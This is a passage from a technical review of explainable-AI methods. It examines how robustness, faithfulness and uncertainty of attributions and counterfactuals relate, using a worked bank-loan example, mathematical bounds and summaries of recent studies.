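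The consistent order is weaker evidence than it seems, because OSR as defined doesn't adjust for the size of the attributions. An explainer that divided all its results by ten would score ten times better, so differences in scale between explainers could produce the same order on every network. The researchers also set δ to 5. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a change of 5 in the predicted class's score multiplies or divides its odds by about 148, so inputs can count as similar even when the model is much less certain about one of them.

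Even when two inputs get the same output, their correct explanations can differ. Someone who earns 26 thousand and owes 11 thousand gets the same grade as the refused applicant, but the SHAP values are −7 and −3 instead of −8 and −2. Under OSR, this difference counts as a lack of robustness, although both explanations are exactly right.

### Changes that stay close to the data

On tabular data, random noise can also create records unlike any real case, such as the ones with negative capital gains in Burger's experiment. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) instead vary a record by moving it towards real ones. They group the data into clusters of about ten records and represent each cluster by its most central record. They then pick one of the central records near the original and move each numerical feature a small part of the way towards it,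 5% on average by default. Categorical features occasionally switch to the central record's value. They keep the variations that have the same predicted class as the original, and their robustness score is the average rank correlation between the original explanation and the new ones.

On census data, explanations scored higher under these changes than under random noise. This may be partly because the changes were smaller, since the researchers did not match them to the noise in size. With a threshold of 0.80 and explanations that combined three explainers, the share of robust cases ranged from 79.1% on ocean data to zero on a mushroom dataset. The mushroom networks classified every case correctly, so correct predictions don't guarantee robust explanations.

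There is no correct robustness score to compare with, so Vascotto and colleagues checked whether their score predicted which cases three different networks would classify alike. On this check, a result of 0.5 is no better than chance. Their method, which makes the robustness test more realistic by staying close to the data, beat random noise on five of the seven datasets where the check was possible. On the census data, however, it scored 0.70 and random noise scored 0.83, so staying close to the data did not always make the score more informative.

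### An explainer that always gives the same answer

An explainer can be perfectly robust and reveal nothing about the model. Suppose one returns the same slopes, 1 for income and −1 for debt, for every applicant and every model. Its average change, worst-case change, Lipschitz estimate and OSR are all zero, and its ranking never changes. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation has the best possible max-sensitivity.

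A measure of faithfulness exposes the problem. Yeh and colleagues use infidelity:

infidelity = average of [I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²,

where I is a random but substantial change to the input. The first term is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual change. Lowering income by 10 thousand in the bank's linear model lowers the grade by 5 points. The constant explainer predicts 10, a squared error of 25. The gradient map predicts 5, so its error is zero.

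This model's gradient map is also the same for every applicant, so giving every applicant the same explanation is not a defect in itself. But when the bank retrains the model and the income weight becomes 0.3, the gradient map changes to match, while the constant explainer still returns 1.

Robustness and faithfulness can improve together. Yeh and colleagues found that on handwritten digits, smoothing reduced the gradient map's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Kiourti and colleagues, however, found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust explainer but the least faithful. The studies measured faithfulness differently. Kiourti and colleagues replaced large sets of pixels with baseline values and correlated the change in output with the sum of the attributions. So whether smoothing improves faithfulness may depend on the kind of change the explanation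 should predict, as well as on the amount of smoothing.

Anani and colleagues computed gradient and guided backpropagation maps at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18 network. Both methods produced almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. These maps had some of the highest shares of certified pixels, but they did no better than chance at identifying which of four photographs in a grid contained a given class.

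Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test for explainers that ignore the model. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so an explanation that stays the same cannot depend on that learning. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, failed this test.

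The result can depend on how one compares the maps. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of an image network and found a rank correlation of only 0.17 between the gradient maps before and after. When they ignored the signs of the attributions, the correlation rose to 0.57. The choice of images matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to the random weights.

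Passing the test proves little, although failing it is a serious warning. For example, an explainer could add up a network's weights and use the total to seed a random-number generator. It would pass because new weights would give new attributions. It would also be perfectly robust, because for any one network it would return the same random numbers for every input.

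## Whether one principle connects uncertainty and robustness

The explainer that turns a network's weights into random attributions is perfectly robust to changes in the input but very uncertain across models, so no single number can measure both robustness and uncertainty in every case. A weaker connection between the two may still hold, and the unified principles that Löfström and colleagues call for would depend on one.

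If an explanation is a function of an uncertain input and an uncertain model, and robustness limits how fast that function can change, then small errors in the input and the model can cause only small errors in the explanation. Robustness would therefore limit how much uncertainty propagates to the explanation.

The first premise needs a minor correction because LIME's explanations also depend on its random draws, but these can count as another uncertain quantity. The second premise is weaker because robustness tests usually change the input and keep the model fixed, so they don't measure how fast the explanation changes with the model.

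### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

Take a fixed model and an explainer without random draws. Suppose the explainer has a Lipschitz constant L over all plausible inputs, so that ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for any two of them. Let X be the uncertain input and X′ an independent copy, meaning a second draw from the same distribution. The average squared distance between two independent draws of anything is twice its total variance, which is the sum of the variances of its components. Therefore

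2 Var(e(X)) = E‖e(X) − e(X′)‖² ≤ L² E‖X − X′‖² = 2L² Var(X),

and dividing by 2 gives

Var(e(X)) ≤ L² Var(X).

The errors don't have to be small, normally distributed or independent across features. The proof also compares only inputs that can occur. It never uses the explanation of the average input, because that input may not exist if a feature is a category such as "owns a home".

For the bank's linear model, SHAP has L = 1. If the applicant's stated debt has an error with a standard deviation of 2, the input variance is 4. Debt's SHAP value also has a variance of 4, so the bound is exact. If the same error is in income instead, income's SHAP value has a variance of only 1, but the bound is still 4 because debt has the larger weight and determines L.

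A small variance in turn makes large deviations improbable. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that an explanation is at least t away from its mean is at most Var(e(X)) / t². With a variance of 4, a deviation of 10 points or more has a probability of at most 4%. If the errors in debt are normally distributed, the probability is below one in a million. Chebyshev's bound is much looser because it holds for every distribution with that variance.

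The link is even closer for tests that measure average change. Let e(x) be the reported explanation, and let the test draw X from the real distribution of input errors. Then

E‖e(X) − e(x)‖² = Var(e(X)) + ‖E[e(X)] − e(x)‖².

The left side is the average squared change, which measures robustness. The right side is the propagated variance plus the squared distance between the mean explanation and the reported one. The applicant earns 29 thousand, give or take 2 thousand, and the grade stops rising at 30 thousand. The income slope changes by 0.5 in a quarter of the draws, so the average squared change is 0.0625, of which about 0.047 is variance.

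In this case, one batch of explainer runs measures both robustness and uncertainty, but only if the noise in the test matches the real errors. A test with an arbitrary noise level may give a variance far from the one caused by a misread payslip.

### Three counterexamples

An explanation can have a small variance without being robust. Suppose an attribution jumps from 0 to 10 on a set of plausible inputs with a total probability of 0.0001, and is 0 on all the others. Its variance is 10² × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 0.01, so its standard deviation is about 0.1. Yet two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close and still have attributions 10 apart, so the attribution has no finite Lipschitz constant.

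The jump is consistent with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of such a deviation to about 0.0001, the rate at which the jump occurs. But an event that is rare under random errors can be easy for an attacker to find. An attacker like those simulated by Ghorbani and colleagues needs only one such input, while a simulation with 10,000 random draws has a 37% chance of including none.

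An explanation can also be robust to changes in the input and still be uncertain. If f(x) = θx, the gradient is θ for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is zero, but it is exactly as uncertain as θ. In the bank's model with 400 borrowers, adding rent leaves the gradient perfectly robust to the input but raises the standard error of the income weight from 0.067 to about 0.47, almost as large as the weight of 0.5.

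In the reverse case, the function is known exactly but varies rapidly, as f(x) = sin(100x) / 100 does. Its gradient, cos(100x), falls from 1 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 0.031, although the output always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. If x is also known exactly, the gradient explanation has no uncertainty, but its Lipschitz constant is 100.

The variance inequality also applies if the error in x is normally distributed. For a standard deviation of 0.001, its upper bound on the gradient's variance is 0.01, which is almost exactly the true variance where the gradient changes fastest. For a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 100, but the true variance is 0.5 because the gradient stays between −1 and 1.

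### Including the model

The obvious repair is to require that the explanation also changes slowly with the model. Let Lₓ be the Lipschitz constant for changes in the input and L_θ the constant for changes in the model's parameters, both for the explanation averaged over the explainer's random draws. If the errors in the input and the parameters are independent, the law of total variance gives

Var(R) ≤ Lₓ² Var(X) + L_θ² Var(θ) + explainer variability.

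For f(x) = θx, Lₓ is 0 and L_θ is 1, so all the variance comes from the second term. The inequality is a general principle, but ordinary robustness tests estimate only Lₓ. Explainer variability must be measured separately, because there is no meaningful distance between two random seeds.

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) require explanations to change little not only under input noise, but also when features become redundant, the model is updated or the data shift slightly. They propose a set of scores, each equal to 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation.

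Their results suggest why one score would not be enough. They compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, a related method that measures each unit's activity against a reference. On activity-recognition data, the two methods had nearly the same Δ under input noise, 0.997 and 0.994. But between versions of the model, Δ was 0.32 for integrated gradients and 0.78 for DeepLIFT. These figures may be unreliable, because the same table gives SHAP a Δ of −0.29, and an average distance cannot be negative.

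Sengupta and colleagues call reliability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a useful explanation. One of their own tests casts doubt on whether it is necessary. Gradient times input scored only 0.21 for consistency over time, but a model using the features it ranked highest still explained 87% of the variation in the target. The same test supports the claim that reliability is not sufficient, since a constant explainer scored a perfect 1 for consistency but its features explained none of the variation.

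### Why multiplied constants give loose bounds

The usual way to estimate a pipeline's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its steps. The product can be too large because it assumes that the same change in the input is the worst case for every step, and such a change may not exist. Suppose one step multiplies income by 10 and divides debt by 10, and the next step does the opposite. Each step has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the two steps together return the original values, so their true constant is 1. The variance bound uses the square of the constant, so it is 10,000 times too large.

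Errors of this kind grow quickly with the number of steps. If each of ten steps has a bound twice as large as necessary, the product is 1,024 times too large and the variance bound is more than a million times too large.

Sengupta and colleagues also multiply constants. Their first theorem bounds the average change in the explanation by L_E × L_f × ε, where L_E is the explainer's constant, L_f is the model's constant and ε is the size of the input change. The theorem treats the explanation as a function of the model's output alone, which is a more basic problem than a loose bound. The refused applicant and someone who earns 26 thousand and owes 11 thousand get the same grade but different SHAP values. No function of the grade can return both explanations, so L_E does not exist, even for SHAP on a linear model with two features.

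Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by working from the Shapley formula. Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two model outputs. When the input changes, each output changes by at most L_f times the size of the change, so each Shapley value changes by at most twice that. Combining d features gives a constant of 2√d × L_f for Euclidean distance.

For the bank, L_f is √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12, so the bound is 3.16, while SHAP's true constant is 1. The variance bound uses the square of the constant, so it is ten times too large. For an image with 150,528 numbers, the bound is 776 × L_f. SHAP's true constant on a linear model never exceeds L_f, however many features there are, so the variance bound for a linear model on such an image would be at least 600,000 times too large. The theorem still supports the qualitative claim that smoother models have more robust SHAP values, but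 its bound is too loose to give useful error bars for an image.

### Explainers without a global constant

Gradient maps of ReLU networks don't have even a loose bound. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates this with f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute. The output is continuous, but the gradient is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger. The inputs (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001) have the same output and are 0.0014 apart, but their gradients are 1.41 apart, a ratio of 1,000. Moving the inputs ten times closer makes the ratio 10,000. The kink at x₁ = x₂ is the same kind that produced the plateaus under input noise.

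SmoothGrad has a finite constant that does not depend on the number of features. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* gives the constant for SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME as the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the averaging noise. This is slightly too small for max(x₁, x₂), where the formula gives 0.5/σ but the true constant is 0.56/σ. Replacing the factor of 1/2 with √(2/π) (about 0.80) gives an upper bound that always holds.

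Smoothing can make the bound useful. With σ = 0.1 and input noise of 0.01 per feature, the variance inequality limits the smoothed gradient's variance at the input (1, 1) to 0.0064. The true variance is 0.0032, compared with 0.5 for the gradient without averaging.

The other option is to keep the jumps in the gradient and count them. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the total change in the gradient between two inputs using the number of kinks between them and the largest change one kink can cause. That largest change depends on the product of the layers' weights, so weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowers the bound.

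The variance inequality can also allow for exceptions. Let β be the probability that two independent draws of the input break the Lipschitz rule, and let D be the largest possible distance between two explanations. Pairs that follow the rule contribute at most what they did before, and each of the others contributes at most D². The inequality becomes

Var(e(X)) ≤ L² Var(X) + βD² / 2.

In the example with the jump of size 10, D is 10 and, away from the jump, L is 0. β is about 0.0002, because either of the two draws can land among the rare inputs. The bound is 0.01, which equals the true variance. Khan and colleagues also let their Lipschitz condition fail for a small share of pairs. Their guarantee may fail more often for the explanation than for the model, because SHAP also queries the model on inputs with some features hidden, where the model may be less smooth.

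### A local bound with a penalty for crossings

Chen and colleagues changed their framework in the same direction. The abstract of their first version defined the explanation distribution for "any Lipschitz-continuous attribution operator". They tested it with occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps. For Grad-CAM, they argued that the assumption holds almost everywhere, because the method is Lipschitz within each region where no unit switches on or off. But attributions can still jump at the boundaries between regions, and their proof required the Lipschitz condition to hold for every pair of models, including pairs on opposite sides of a boundary.

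The later version drops the assumption. It defines the explanation distribution for any measurable explainer, a technical condition that practically every explainer meets, and it moves the jumps into the bound. Take a model θ drawn from the exact posterior and pair it with a model θ′ from the user's approximation. If no activation boundary separates the two, meaning that the same units are on in both, a local Lipschitz constant L limits the difference between their explanations. If a boundary does separate them, the difference is at most D. In simplified form, the distance between the ideal explanation distribution P and the approximate one Q is then

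W₁(P, Q) ≤ L × (average distance between θ and θ′) + D × Pr(θ and θ′ are on different sides of a boundary).

A single unit that computes max(0, x − θ) can be explained by its slope at x = 1, which is 1 if θ is below 1 and 0 otherwise. In this example, θ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its mean is 0.80 under the exact posterior and 0.85 under the approximation. The slope is 0 for 2.3% of the exact draws and 6.7% of the approximate ones, so W₁ is 0.044. The bound can be computed by pairing each exact θ with θ + 0.05. The two values fall on different sides of the boundary at 1 when the exact θ is between 0.95 and 1, which happens with probability 4.4%. Since L is 0 and D is 1, the bound is also 0.044. No bound based on a global Lipschitz constant exists here.

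The bound is much less informative for a large network. If each of 10,000 units independently has a one in a thousand chance of switching, at least one switches in more than 99.99% of pairs. The penalty is then almost D, so the bound guarantees practically nothing, even though most of the switches may hardly affect the explanation. A useful bound for such a network would have to account for how much each switch changes the explanation.

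Chen and colleagues also compare the distributions of explanations before and after a change in the input. The argument is similar, except that each model can be paired with itself. The two distributions differ little if the input change is small and few of the models have an activation boundary between the two inputs.

Some changes to the input should also change the explanation. If a voltage recording starts four samples later, a faithful explainer's relevance map should too. The result therefore allows the user to shift the delayed recording's map back into alignment with the original before comparing them. Shifting only reorders the points in a map, so shifting two maps by the same amount does not change the distance between them.

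### A test with six distortions

Chen and colleagues measured these changes for occlusion maps from their ensemble of five networks. They applied six kinds of distortion to 7,214 recordings of power disturbances. The table gives the results for the 3,366 recordings from the seven harder classes. The second column shows the size of each distortion when applied to a plain sine wave, as a share of the wave's size. The fourth shows the Wasserstein distance between the five networks' relevance values before and after the distortion, averaged over the points of the map.

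| Distortion | Size of change | Correlation of mean maps | Change in relevance distributions | Change in overlap with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 30 dB | 3% | 0.287 | 0.497 | −0.095 |
| Noise, 20 dB | 10% | 0.112 | 0.562 | −0.104 |
| Amplitude × 1.05 | 5% | 0.658 | 0.115 | +0.004 |
| Amplitude × 0.95 | 5% | 0.698 | 0.090 | +0.020 |
| Shift by +4 samples | 39% | 0.818 | 0.007 | −0.019 |
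| Shift by −4 samples | 39% | 0.815 | 0.006 | −0.004 |

At 20 dB, where the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, the mean map had almost nothing in common with the original. Only about a third of the most relevant points stayed among the most relevant. The overlap with the true disturbance fell by 0.104, so the maps also became less accurate.

The size of a change was a poor guide to its effect. Noise at 30 dB is smaller than a 5% change in amplitude, but it altered the maps far more. The shifts were by far the largest changes and, after alignment, had the smallest effect. A global Lipschitz constant would have to be large enough for the noise, so it would greatly overstate the effect of the other distortions. To find out how measurement error affects an explanation, an engineer therefore has to test the kind of error the equipment produces.

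Jumps are unlikely to be the main cause of the noise results, because occlusion maps change continuously with the input. One possible cause is that a confident classifier gives nearly the same probability whichever part of the recording is covered. The map would then consist of tiny differences, which noise can easily reorder.

The experiment measures the quantity that the input-stability result bounds, but it doesn't test the bound, because the researchers did not report a local constant or how often the networks crossed a boundary. It covers only one explainer and one small architecture.

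### Uncertainty as the starting point

Sokol and Hüllermeier (2025), in *All You Need for Counterfactual Explainability Is Principled and Reliable Estimate*, start from uncertainty instead of deriving limits on it from robustness. They argue that explanation should begin with good estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and that most other desirable properties would follow from these. They make this case for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the decision. For example, the bank could tell the refused applicant that it would have lent to someone with the same debt and an income of 35 thousand.

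A counterfactual can be correct but useless, for example if it describes a person who could not exist. Researchers have therefore listed many properties a good counterfactual should have, each usually with its own measure. Sokol and Hüllermeier restate several of these properties as conditions on uncertainty.

| Property of the counterfactual | Condition on uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Plausible: it could occur in real life | Low epistemic uncertainty at the counterfactual |
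| Discriminative: it clearly belongs to the other class | Low aleatoric uncertainty around it |
| Robust: it survives new data and retraining | Little variation in either kind of uncertainty nearby |
| Feasible: realistic steps lead to it | Low epistemic uncertainty at every step |
| Similar and sparse: it is close to the original and changes few features | None; needs a measure of distance |
| Stable: similar applicants get similar counterfactuals | None; needs a measure of distance |

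Because epistemic uncertainty is high where the model has seen little data, the restatement means that one estimate can replace several improvised checks for unrealistic cases. But "robust" in this table refers to changes in the data and the model. Robustness to small input changes corresponds to stability, which Sokol and Hüllermeier acknowledge is impractical to define through uncertainty.

Suppose a model is equally certain that the bank would lend to people with a high income and some debt and to people with a modest income and no debt. An applicant halfway between the two groups could receive a counterfactual from either. A slight rise in income would switch the advice from paying off debt to earning more, even though the model is certain about both groups.

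In a later version of the paper, they and a co-author tested the idea on nine tabular datasets, using ensembles of 20 small neural networks to estimate uncertainty. Their method moves the original input step by step towards the desired class, penalising epistemic uncertainty in the surrounding area. Once the desired class has a probability of at least 50%, it also penalises aleatoric uncertainty. One variant penalised only uncertainty, and the other also penalised distance from the original input.

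Compared with four existing methods, the uncertainty-only variant did better on validity (how confidently the model assigns the desired class) and discriminativeness, but poorly on similarity, sparsity, stability and plausibility. Adding distance markedly improved similarity, plausibility and stability, where this variant scored best of all the methods, but somewhat reduced validity and discriminativeness. The researchers attribute part of the uncertainty-only variant's weak result to the evaluation, because the measures of similarity, stability and plausibility are calculated from distances. Even so, the experiment counts against the "all you need" in the title, since the best overall version also needed distance.

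They also acknowledge that reliable estimates of uncertainty are hard, and sometimes impossible, to obtain, and that the estimates depend on the assumed class of models. A linear classifier, for instance, becomes more confident the farther an input is from its decision boundary, even where it has no data, so low uncertainty would not show that a counterfactual is plausible. They add that explanations might have to become probabilistic, which would make them harder for lay people to follow, and that someone who can only query a model from outside may have no access to its uncertainty.

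Sokol and Hüllermeier suggest extending the approach to other explanations, including attributions, for instance by basing a feature's importance on how robust it is to epistemic uncertainty. They have not yet tested this. The extended approach could show the bank that its income weight is poorly determined once rent is in the model, which measuring robustness to the input cannot do. It would not flag the slope of sin(100x) / 100, because nothing about that function is uncertain.

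## Whether uncertain predictions have less robust explanations

Although no general principle ties uncertainty to robustness, uncertain predictions might still tend to have less robust explanations on real data. If they do, a bank, for example, could withhold or double-check the explanations of its least certain predictions without testing every explanation. This would save computation, because estimating a model's uncertainty about a prediction usually takes much less computation than explaining the prediction and testing the explanation.

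### Deferring uncertain cases

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose comparing each prediction's epistemic uncertainty with a threshold. Predictions above it either go to a more thorough explainer or get no explanation for the time being. If the user defers a share ν of the cases, the cost relative to explaining all of them is

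q = m/d + (1 − ν),

where m is the number of model runs needed to estimate uncertainty and d the number needed for an explanation. A network with dropout needs 50 runs for the uncertainty and LIME needs 5,000 for an explanation, so deferring half of the cases reduces the cost to 51%.

The researchers used four tabular datasets: wine quality, dry beans, rice varieties and proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*. They trained five models on each: logistic regression, a random forest, a small neural network and two kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM and CatBoost. They measured epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among resampled models, trees or dropout runs. For the boosted trees, they used the uncertainty of a separate random forest. They then added normally distributed noise, removed values or shuffled feature values between cases, and attacked the neural network with three adversarial methods.

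At each strength of disturbance, the researchers averaged the epistemic uncertainty and Kendall's τ over up to 100 cases. Kendall's τ compares the feature rankings before and after the disturbance, and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are reversed. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between the two averages across the strengths. Nearly all combinations of dataset, model and explainer had a correlation below −0.6, which the researchers call strong. The correlations were weaker for LIME than for SHAP, weaker for SmoothGrad than for integrated gradients, and weaker on the protein data than on the other three datasets. With shuffled features, the correlations were often weaker than −0.6. In a further test on photographs of tomato leaves, the correlation was −1.0 for both integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

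These figures are weak evidence about individual predictions, because each comes from only three to seven pairs of averages. Suppose that under mild noise, case A has an uncertainty of 0.1 and a τ of 0.8, and case B has 0.2 and 0.9. Under strong noise, A has 0.3 and 0.4, and B has 0.4 and 0.5. The average uncertainty rises from 0.15 to 0.35 while the average τ falls from 0.85 to 0.45, so the correlation between the averages is −1. Yet at both noise levels, B is more uncertain than A and has the more robust explanation.

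A second experiment avoids this problem. On the wine, bean and rice data, the researchers sorted cases into thirds by the random forest's uncertainty before adding any noise, and took 50 from each third. At all three noise levels and on all three datasets, SHAP rankings changed most in the most uncertain third, by a wide margin. The other two thirds differed much less from each other.

They then measured what deferral would achieve, using 500 cases at ten noise levels. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for all cases and the one after it is for the more certain half. The spread is the standard deviation of the forest's uncertainty divided by its mean. The last column gives the share of the forest's SHAP explanations with a τ of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as stable. (The shares before the arrows follow from their published precision and recall.)

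| Dataset | Spread of uncertainty | Mean τ: random forest, SHAP | Mean τ: neural network, LIME | Stable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.50 | 0.740 → 0.777 | 0.747 → 0.725 | 64.5% → 73.5% |
| Dry beans | 1.57 | 0.821 → 0.937 | 0.635 → 0.692 | 81.1% → 99.6% |
| Rice | 1.44 | 0.879 → 0.965 | 0.751 → 0.811 | 87.7% → 100% |

On the wine data, deferral made the LIME explanations slightly less robust. Uncertainty varied little between wines, so it could not separate them well. Deferring only the most uncertain tenth of cases would remove mostly unstable explanations on the bean data, where about 89% of the explanations in that tenth were unstable. On the wine data, about 62% of the explanations in that tenth were stable, hardly fewer than in the whole dataset. Deferring half of the cases also discards 39% to 43% of the stable explanations on all three datasets. Since the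 experiment measured uncertainty on the noisy inputs, some of the gain from deferral may come from filtering out the noisiest ones.

Mikriukov and colleagues did not measure whether rerouting uncertain cases to a more thorough explainer helps. Rerouting should help when the explainer's sampling causes the instability. But the SHAP values for the random forest come from TreeSHAP, which doesn't sample, so using more compute to calculate the same values would leave them just as sensitive to noise.

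They also conclude that explanations are more faithful when the prediction is certain, because replacing the top SHAP features with typical values changed the model's output more in those cases. But a small change doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. In the bank's linear model, replacing the refused applicant's income with the average changes the grade by 8 points, while for someone who earns 39 thousand it changes the grade by 0.5. SHAP assigns income exactly these amounts, −8 and −0.5, so the two explanations are equally faithful. A fairer test would compare the effect of replacing a case's top features with the effect of replacing random features in the same case.

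### Choosing the kind of explanation

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also reject explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, because the model has seen too little similar data for its behaviour to be informative. Otherwise, they choose the kind of explanation based on aleatoric uncertainty. When it is high, the classes overlap and a small change can alter the decision, so they give a counterfactual, which should be close to the original input. When it is low, the classes are well separated, so they give an attribution, which should be robust. At the bank, an applicant with a grade of 54 would learn how to get above 55, and one with a grade of 20 would see the contributions of income and debt.

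They tested this on ten small datasets with a classifier that predicts the majority class among a case's seven nearest neighbours in the training data. The counterfactual was the nearest training case whose label differed from the prediction. For SHAP, they measured robustness with the local Lipschitz estimate, which rises as robustness falls. A positive correlation in the SHAP columns therefore means that more uncertain predictions have less robust explanations, although the paper's tables label these figures as correlations with robustness.

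The columns use three measures of aleatoric uncertainty, one based on the labels of nearby cases, one on the distances to the centre of each class, and one on a random forest. The arrows show the effect of rejecting the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

| Dataset | Distance to counterfactual (nearby labels) | SHAP (nearby labels) | SHAP (class centres) | SHAP (random forest) |
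|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −0.83 | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.28 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.07 |
| Ecoli | −0.53 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.08 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.39 |
| Glass | −0.55 | 0.36 → 0.53 | 0.19 → 0.33 | 0.14 → 0.11 |
| Heart | −0.79 | 0.21 → 0.48 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| Ionosphere | −0.61 | −0.30 → 0.18 | 0.05 → 0.11 | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| Iris | −0.58 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.33 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.17 |
| Liver | −0.82 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.32 |
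| Parkinson | −0.89 | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.41 → 0.32 |
| Sonar | −0.82 | −0.15 → −0.05 | 0.05 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.17 |
| Wine (178 records) | −0.45 | −0.31 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.39 |

Most of the SHAP correlations are positive, but few are strong. Rejection raised the average correlation from 0.21 to 0.43 for the measure based on nearby labels but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.27 for the random forest, so it is not clear that removing epistemic uncertainty generally strengthens the relationship.

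The correlations with counterfactual distance look much stronger, but the design nearly guarantees them. If the seven neighbours have different labels, at least one label differs from the prediction, so the counterfactual is among those seven. If they all have the same label, the counterfactual must be farther away than all of them. The random forest's uncertainty doesn't use the seven neighbours, and its correlation with counterfactual distance ranged from −0.69 on the Parkinson data to +0.30 on Ionosphere.

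A close counterfactual may also be poor advice because it lies where the classes mix. Sokol and Hüllermeier want low aleatoric uncertainty around a counterfactual so that it clearly belongs to the other class. An applicant who is advised to reach a grade just above 55, and does, could easily fall short again the next time the model is retrained.

The evidence for rejecting explanations consists of one glass sample and one handwritten digit, each the most epistemically uncertain in its test set. The glass sample was an outlier on the two features that SHAP ranked highest, and the digit's counterfactual made no sense. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether rejected explanations are less robust in general.

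### Language models and human judgment

Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, found that uncertain predictions can even have more plausible explanations, meaning ones that agree more with people. They trained five language models, each with 110 to 350 million parameters, to classify short texts. People had marked the words that mattered in each test text, and the researchers measured an explanation's plausibility by how well its highest-ranked words matched the marked ones. They added seven kinds of noise to the texts, including synonyms, typing errors and hidden words.

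The table gives the rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty, estimated with dropout, and plausibility. Each range covers the five models and four gradient-based explainers, using only texts that the model classified correctly.

| Dataset | Annotated test texts | Original texts | Including noisy texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 62 | −0.37 to 0.04 | −0.38 to −0.07 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 1,659 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
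| HateXplain (hate speech) | 1,142 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

The expected negative relationship appears only on the film reviews. With 62 texts, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.25, so most of the values for the original reviews are compatible with zero.

Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on untidy text, such as tweets, become better at finding the important words when they are uncertain. They did not train the same model on clean and noisy versions of one dataset, so this remains a hypothesis. On HateXplain, some kinds of noise reduced both uncertainty and plausibility, which would also produce a positive correlation between the two, but the correlation was present without noise. The texts themselves could also cause it. A random ranking scores higher when people have marked a larger share of the words, so if the model is less certain about such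 texts, the correlation will be positive for every explainer. The SemEval correlations are in fact nearly the same for all models and explainers.

None of this directly contradicts the tabular results, because the studies made different comparisons. Mikriukov and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues compared explanations from the same model with each other, mostly after small numerical changes. Marjanović and colleagues compared explanations with human judgment after changes to words. An explanation can match the words people marked and still change after a typo, or it can stay the same while highlighting a word nobody marked.

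Based on their robustness results, they also propose that a fragile explanation can warn of an unreliable prediction when the model's uncertainty estimate is too low. When they replaced some letters with digits, the BERT model's accuracy on film reviews fell steeply while its uncertainty hardly rose. Explanations from three of the four methods also changed more under this noise than when words were replaced with synonyms. They did not test whether uncertainty and robustness were correlated across individual texts.

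### Whether added uncertainty reaches the attributions

If epistemic uncertainty makes explanations less reliable, adding such uncertainty to one feature should visibly change that feature's attribution. Schiller and colleagues call this property "conveyance". They tested it on uncertainty attributions, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction's uncertainty.

One method takes the variance of each feature's attributions over repeated random passes through a network. This connects measuring the uncertainty of an explanation with explaining the uncertainty of a prediction. If the attributions in each pass add up to the prediction, the variance of the prediction equals the sum of all the attributions' variances and covariances. This argument holds only for explainers that make no random draws of their own, so it doesn't apply to LIME or sampled SHAP.

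Their test moves one feature to four standard deviations above its average, where the model has seen little data, and checks whether the feature rises in the ranking of uncertainty attributions:

relative rank improvement = (old rank − new rank) / old rank.

A rise from fifth to first place scores 0.8. On a wine dataset with 11 features, the average score was between 0.70 and 0.72 for gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, so these methods conveyed the added uncertainty. The average was about −0.50 for SHAP and −2.01 for LIME.

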